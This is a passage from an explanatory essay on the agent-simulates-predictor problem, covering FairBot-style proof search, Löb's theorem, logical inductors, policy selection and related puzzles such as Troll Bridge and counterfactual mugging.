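In an online discussion of ASP, a reader suggested fixing the problem by changing only the predictor, so that it searches for a proof that the agent takes one box and fills the large box exactly when it finds one. This would settle what happens when the search fails, and the reader thought it would also solve the problem the way FairBot solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. Slepnev answered that the payoff-comparing agent would still take both boxes, for the same reason as before. To get FairBot-style cooperation, the agent's search has to be one-sided too.

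The formal version of ASP bears him out, because with an empty box as the default its predictor already works this way.

The reader replied that the predictor needs only a short proof that the agent takes one box whenever the box is full, and was fairly sure that an argument from Löb's theorem would do the rest. That is correct, but it places the burden on the agent:

1. Suppose that "A()=1" has a proof within N. Then P() returns 1.
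2. The agent can check that proof, so it proves "P()=1".
3. The one-sided agent then returns 1.

These steps prove that if "A()=1" has a proof within N, then A()=1, which is the premise of the bounded theorem. The third step fails for the payoff-comparing agent because it takes both boxes once it knows that the large one is full.

### The direction of the search

Löb's theorem applies equally to good and bad outcomes. Filan discusses this with Oesterheld, who researches games between programs that read each other's code, in the 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof. If two programs each output a label when they find a proof that the other outputs it, both will output that label, even if it is "defect". Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says the designer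 should choose a good one.

Duclaux and colleagues work out what happens when the programs search in different directions. They call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and pair it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. If M = N and both programs use the same proof system, their results carry over to Newcomb's problem:

| Agent | Predictor | Outcome | Agent's payoff |
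|---|---|---|---|
| One box on proof that the large box is full | Fills it on proof of one box | One box, full | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes on proof that the large box is empty | Leaves it empty on proof of both boxes | Both boxes, empty | $1,000 |
| One box on proof that the large box is full | Leaves it empty on proof of both boxes | Both boxes, full | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes on proof that the large box is empty | Fills it on proof of one box | One box, empty | $0 |

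Each program takes the opposite action if its search fails. The first two rows need large bounds, while the other two hold for any bound. Critch and others had left the mixed pairing as an open problem, which has a short solution. In the third row, swapping the labels 1 and 2 turns each program into the other. The axioms are symmetric in the two labels, so the swap also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, the agent would have proved that an empty box was full. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

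The predictor is wrong in the last two rows, even though its system proves nothing false, because it falls back on its default when its search fails. The one-sided agent's success in ASP thus depends on the predictor leaving the box empty by default. With the opposite default and equal bounds, the agent does even better, but the predictor is wrong.

### A box that is always full

Now replace the predictor with a program that fills the large box for everyone:

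```
def P():
    return 1
```

The agent proves "P()=1" in a few lines and takes only the large box. It gets $1,000,000, although taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000. Slepnev's 2010 agent proves both payoffs and takes both boxes.

FairBot has the same weakness, since it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a fault, and give the deliberately silly example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly will not, so it is technically a partner that always cooperates. Nobody thinks this gives the host a reason to cooperate by spreading it.

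Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem would take one box only if it also proved that the predictor leaves the box empty for a program that always takes both boxes. A box that is always full fails this test, so the agent takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000.

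In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can run this test by giving its opponent different code to read. P() takes no input, so the agent would have to find its own code inside P() and replace it with another program's.

The test also makes the agent harder to predict. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires proving that FairBot's search fails, which relies on the consistency of FairBot's system. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for this part. In ASP, the agent could instead simulate the predictor's failed search, but the predictor would have to prove, within N symbols, that its own search of length N fails. Duclaux and colleagues note that a stronger system no longer solves the problem when searches are bounded, and whether such a proof fits within N symbols is the open question about certificates for failed searches. So it is not known whether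 the prudent agent gets the $1,000,000.

Oesterheld finds PrudentBot "hacky" because it checks what an opponent does against some other program, when the more natural question is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. In the interview, he and Filan consider a program that first looks for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. Oesterheld expects trouble because anyone predicting this program has to prove that the first search fails.

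In ASP the problem is worse if M is large. The agent would first look for a proof of "A()=2 implies P()=1" and take both boxes if it found one. This works when the box is always full. But if the predictor had proved "A()=1", the agent could check that proof and learn that P()=1, which proves the implication. It would then take both boxes, so a sound predictor leaves the large box empty and the agent again gets only $1,000. If the first search stops before the agent can check the predictor's proof, it becomes Nesov's guard again, and the predictor again has to predict that the guard finds nothing.

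How much the lost $1,000 matters is also debatable. Oesterheld says it depends on who wrote the other program. An inanimate object that happens to "cooperate" deserves nothing in return, but a program that looks like CooperateBot may be part of a test. Its author might choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Filan objects that far more things are inanimate than strategic, and that in actual tournaments some people just write bad programs, which a good program should exploit.

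### A strategy for one game

The agent's rule does not involve money, so the agent cannot take into account several changes to the problem, including the always-full box. In the table below, the payoff-comparing agent is Slepnev's from 2010, with M large enough to simulate the predictor.

| Problem | Returns 1 at once | One-sided agent | Payoff-comparing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASP | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
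| Large box always full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Large box always empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| ASP with $2,000,000 in the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The one-sided agent is better than the program that immediately returns 1, because it can recognise a full box. But it still leaves the small box behind when that box holds $2,000,000. It also cannot choose between the $100 cheque and the envelope, because that problem has no predictor.

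The one-sided agent passes one of Slepnev's tests for the limited predictor problem. Extra spaces in the copy of its code don't affect its choice, because it reasons about what P() returns rather than comparing program texts. But it fails if the numbers of the two actions are switched. If 2 meant taking only the large box, a predictor that proved "A()=2" would fill that box, and the agent would then return 1 and take both. A sound predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the large box empty. The agent finds no proof that the box is full, so it returns 2 and takes only the empty box.

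The rule is close to a payoff-first search without the pass for $1,001,000. An agent running that search begins by looking for a proof that one box pays $1,000,000. If the predictor has proved "A()=1", the agent can find such a proof by checking the predictor's, and it takes one box, so the bounded theorem applies to it as well. But the designer has to remove the $1,001,000 pass, which requires knowing that this payoff is out of reach in ASP and available when the box is always full. The one-sided rule is therefore a strategy that its designer has worked out for one game, and it doesn't give an agent a way to work out such a strategy for itself.

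Research on program equilibrium mostly requires no more than this. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one, and two FairBots with large enough bounds are an example. The player who submits a program knows the payoffs and has already made the decision. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept that programs transparent to one another can cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the bounded version by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

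Other programs cooperate without searching for proofs. The oldest kind cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single extra space can prevent cooperation. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's programs simply cooperate; otherwise they run the opponent's code and copy its action. The random cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. The number of nested simulations averages about 1/ε, which Filan thinks is wasteful compared with a single proof. Oesterheld says his programs and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, and his basic version cooperates with CooperateBot too.

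Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but questions how many real programs anyone can prove things about. He and Filan both treat the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs players might have about one another. Filan says he does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

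## Settling the choice at an early stage of reasoning

The one-sided agent takes one box only because its designer worked out in advance which proof it should look for. A more general agent would work out for itself, partway through its search, that it should stop and take one box. According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, an online post about agents that learn by trying things out, a proof-based agent very probably could not do this, but an agent reasoning with probabilities might.

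### Two conditions on a stopping point

In the comment's version of ASP, the agent reasons in PA and has far more time than the predictor, which reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If the agent used only a small part of its time, it would be a capped agent. A capped agent can succeed here, but in the envelope problem it takes the $100 cheque when it ought to keep thinking.

The agent therefore needs a reason to stop that applies in ASP and not in the envelope problem. It might reason that if it takes one box now, the predictor can prove this and fill the large box, and that no further thinking could earn it more than $1,000,000. For this argument to work, two conditions must hold at the same point in the search:

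- **Early enough:** the agent can prove that if it took one box now, the predictor would find a proof of this within N.
- **Late enough:** the agent can prove that the predictor reaches no false conclusion within N, and so never fills the large box for an agent that takes both.

The second condition rules out the $1,001,000 payoff. Without that condition, the agent would have proved what it gets for taking one box, but a longer search might still find a higher payoff.

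According to the comment, it is very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of the bounded form of Löb's theorem. The earlier example of a cap shows how far apart the conditions are. If N is 10^10,000, the predictor can write out a search of up to 9,996 symbols. A proof that the predictor reaches no false conclusion within N also shows that its system has no contradiction of that length. By Friedman and Pudlák's results, such a proof takes at least N^ε symbols for some ε above zero. If ε were 0.01, that would be 10^100 symbols. A larger N widens the gap, because the longest search the predictor can write out grows with the number of digits in N, while the proof's minimum length grows with a power of N.

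Both conditions could be weaker. The predictor might prove the choice without writing out the search, and the agent needs to know only that if the predictor proves "A()=1", then A()=1. But as with the capped agent, Löb's theorem turns a short proof of this implication into a fairly short proof of "A()=1", and an agent that found the second proof would take both boxes. An agent that stopped as soon as it had proved the implication might never reach the second proof, so the argument is a serious obstacle but does not rule out a stopping point.

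### Prices for mathematical statements

The commenter expects a suitable stopping point to exist for a logical inductor, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Such a reasoner can be unsure of a mathematical statement that it has not yet proved. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because anything that follows from a statement must be at least as probable as the statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this fact follows from 1+1=2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally sure of both.

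The inductor's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The market runs for a series of days, and later days stand for more computing time. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements. Traders are efficient programs that read each day's prices and place orders to buy or sell.

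A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why this one requirement leads to good reasoning. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that an efficient program can identify, a trader could use that pattern to make unlimited profits. The price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for distant digits of π, where no efficient method of guessing seems to exist.

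The same mechanism lets an inductor trust a reasoner with stronger axioms. Consider the statements "the predictor's system has no contradiction of length 10^n or less" for n = 1, 2, 3, ... If the system is consistent, PA can prove each statement by a finite check, but the checks soon take far longer than n days. If the prices of these statements stayed at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to complete the check, collect $1, and then buy a share in a later statement. It would never risk more than 60 cents at a time, and its profits would have no limit. An inductor's prices must therefore approach $1 long before the checks are complete. *Logical Induction* includes results of this kind for the inductor's own theory and for stronger theories.

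Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because a price of 99 cents is not a proof. To have the same trust, a proof-based agent would need to prove a theorem, which it could then use as a step in proving "A()=1". A high price does not add a theorem that could be used this way. The inductor also never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a theory can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the statement's price settles strictly between $0 and $1. The price of each bounded version of consistency can approach $1 while the price of the unbounded version stays below $1.

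Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor guarantees about how soon they appear. The algorithm also does not make decisions, so an agent in ASP needs a separate rule for turning prices into actions.

### A policy chosen early and carried out late

An agent that learns from experience has to try actions that currently look worse, or it may never discover that they are better. The usual method is to occasionally pick an action at random. *Predictable Exploration* points out that this teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that cannot foresee the random choice leaves the large box empty, so the agent learns that taking only the large box pays nothing.

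The post's remedy is to let an earlier state of the market make the decision, including the decision to experiment. A predictor can foresee the result if it has more time than this early state. The early state chooses a policy, a rule for turning later prices into an action, so that the agent still benefits from its later thinking.

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, worked this out for a series of problems in which the agent has more and more time. In problem n, the agent can run its market for n days. The early stage lasts s days, where s is much smaller than n, for example the logarithm of n:

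```
def A(n):
    early = market prices on day s
    policy = the policy with the highest expected payoff at the early prices
        (on rare occasions, a random policy)
    late = market prices on day n
    return policy(late)
```

The number n may be too long for the early market to have priced any statement that mentions it. The early stage therefore estimates what each policy would earn in an unspecified problem whose early stage lasts s days, and the policy can look at the true n later. The list of candidate policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If the list grew too fast, the top-ranked policy would often be one whose payoff the market had overestimated. With slower growth, a trader has time to profit by betting against all the top-ranked policies, which corrects their prices. Demski did not work out the exact rate but thought it quite likely that a suitable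 one exists.

### The early stage in ASP

Slepnev's predictor has stronger axioms, while his agent has a longer search. Demski argues that these two advantages become one for logical inductors, because an inductor with enough computing time also learns to trust stronger systems. Demski's predictor runs a market for r days, fewer than the agent's n, and fills the large box if the resulting probability that the agent takes one box is at least 95%.

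Suppose that n is 2^40, or about a trillion days, that r is 2^20, or about a million, and that s is 40, the base-2 logarithm of n. If 40 days are enough for sensible prices, the agent and predictor proceed as follows:

1. On day 40, the agent's market cannot have computed the verdict, which depends on a million-day run. But its prices can reflect the fact that a policy of taking one box goes with a full box.
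2. The agent selects the policy "take one box, whatever the later prices are".
3. The predictor has time to run the 40-day stage for itself. It sees which policy the agent has selected and fills the large box.
4. The agent's market runs on to day 2^40. By then the agent can see exactly what the predictor did, but its policy makes no use of this, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

As in ASP, the agent learns the verdict before it acts, but it succeeds because it made the decision that matters before learning the verdict. It also passes the two-problem test that the agent with a fixed cap failed. In a series of problems with cheques and envelopes, the early stage can select the policy "take whichever option the later prices favour", and the later stage then does the long computation about the envelope.

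Because of the 95% threshold, the agent can do slightly better than always taking one box. If it takes one box with a probability just above 95%, and both boxes otherwise, the large box stays full and the agent earns about $50 more on average. Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box in proportion to its confidence. The agent then loses $10,000 and gains only $10 for each percentage point it takes off its probability of taking one box, so its best policy is to always take one box.

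Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it doesn't explain why one early stage is better than another. His results describe only what the agent will eventually do as n grows, and a short early stage delays that outcome. If the early stage s is the base-2 logarithm of n, then n must be 2^1,000,000 for s to reach a million days.

### How long should the early stage be?

The length of the early stage, s, serves the same purpose as the cap for a proof-based agent. If s were larger than r, the predictor could no longer run the stage that selects the policy, and the agent might compute the verdict before selecting a policy. The choice of s therefore depends on the predictor.

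In counterfactual mugging, an early stage of reasoning can be too long however fast the predictor is. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, but an agent that already knows the coin landed tails can only lose $100 by paying. In Demski's version, the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of π is even. If the digit is too remote for the early stage to compute, the agent adopts the policy of paying at that stage. If it is the tenth digit, even a short early stage may have computed it, in which case the agent refuses to pay on tails.

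Shortening the early stage would handle this coin but could spoil the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. The market's first prices may be badly wrong, and might put the policy of taking the $10 bill at less than $5. An agent that chose its policy on the first day could then settle on always taking the $5 bill, and its later stage would carry out this policy however accurate the later prices were. Experiments eventually correct the early prices, so an agent whose early stage keeps growing ends up taking the $10 bill. If the early stage ended on the first day in every problem, these corrections would always come too late to change the policy.

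Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that the agent could look for problems like ASP at the very beginning and decide immediately when it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to detect these problems or decide what to do about them.

| Problem | What the early prices must reflect | What they must not yet reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $10 bills | What each policy earns | Nothing |
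| ASP | A policy of taking one box goes with a full box | The predictor's verdict |
| Counterfactual mugging | The terms of the offer | How the coin landed |
| Planting flowers | The creator runs only agents that will plant | That the agent exists |

In the last problem, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It does well if it selects its policy before it can infer that it exists. But if its axioms describe the agent itself or include what it senses, it may be able to infer its existence from the start, which leaves no stage early enough for policy selection.

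Years later, Richard Ngo proposed adding a still earlier stage, at which the agent would decide how to choose its policy at the early stage. Martín Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much, but also give more power to silly choices made at a very early stage. He thought the general problem was unsolvable, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky enough to start with the right beliefs. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. In the original post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he had written that he would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right stage, but also surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it.

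### Troll Bridge

In one problem, Demski expects every growing early stage to fail. An agent can stay on its side of a bridge for a payoff of 5 or cross for a payoff of 10. But if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. The argument, which he credits mainly to a colleague he calls Sam, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the theorem prover has shown, by the end of the early stage, that crossing pays 0.
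2. If the early prices are consistent enough by then, the agent selects a policy of not crossing.
3. If it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. The agent can carry out these steps itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing pays 0.

From then on, the agent crosses only as an experiment, and each experiment confirms that crossing has a payoff of 0. Shortening the early stage delays the discovery of this proof, but the agent will still find it eventually if the stage keeps growing with n. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth favors crossing. Demski expected such a trader to lose its influence as soon as the theorem prover began to prove that crossing is bad, at least in a market where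 proven statements immediately get a price of $1, but he agreed that this needed a more thorough check.

### Mennen's first stage

Alex Mennen's approach to ASP also has a first stage, in which the agent must settle its choice. The predictor's computing power limits the length of this stage, because the predictor has to simulate it. One objection concerns problems in which the agent must output a simulation of the predictor as well as its choice of boxes. The agent cannot finish that simulation by the time it has to settle its choice.

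Mennen answered that the algorithm would need to change so that, early in its run, the agent looks for ways to divide its output into pieces and considers choosing each piece separately. The agent would need rules of thumb for which divisions to try and how much computing power to use on each. It might also have to prove that it would output the correct simulation, which raises the problem of trusting its own reasoning. Mennen suggested giving that task to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. The objection did not alarm him, since he had meant the algorithm as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not as a fully general one. He had no good answer to another objection, in which the simulation serves as a key.

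The first objection is less of a problem for policy selection, because a policy can be any program that uses the later prices. One such policy is "Take one box, then output what the later stage works out about the predictor."

### Does an impatient agent have reason to take both boxes?

Agents that learn from a series of problems give up something now for a better record later. In an online exchange about ASP, one participant argued that an agent that gives later payoffs much less weight than present ones is right to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor's first guess is fixed and it then expects the agent to repeat its past choice. Compared with always taking one box, always taking both gains $1,000 in the first round and loses $999,000 in each later one. If each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent does better by taking both boxes only if that fraction is below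 one-thousandth.

The other participant accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed, but not for one that can think about the agent before the first round. If the predictor is a logical inductor with access to the agent's code, it can learn from similar cases without having seen the agent play. A one-boxing agent then finds $1,000,000 in the first round, so impatience gives it no reason to take both boxes. The critic also pointed out that in a final round, the agent has no future rewards to give it an incentive. If the agent and predictor both know which round is last, the incentive can unravel backwards through the earlier rounds too.

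The defender of taking both boxes doubted that the predictor could be so reliable in the first round against a much more powerful agent, because the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. The critic answered that the agent could do this but had no reason to. The defender then asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors, it would also learn that taking one box leads to a full box. An agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn, so the defender was interested only in agents that discount the future slightly.

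The critic answered by treating deliberation as a process that takes time, during which the agent can commit itself early enough for a slower predictor to notice. The agent could learn when to do so by spending the first part of its thinking time on smaller practice problems, and might find that deciding early leads to better results in some of them. It might also learn this too late, in which case its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

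The defender thought this "sort of reasonable" and offered a version in which the agent learns over many rounds. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and simulates the agent, which works unless the agent runs programs that require too much computation for the predictor to follow. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, the large box will be full. It can also learn exactly how the predictor's verdict depends on the agent's state, but that knowledge alone guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes. So the agent comes to prefer running programs the predictor can follow and taking one box.
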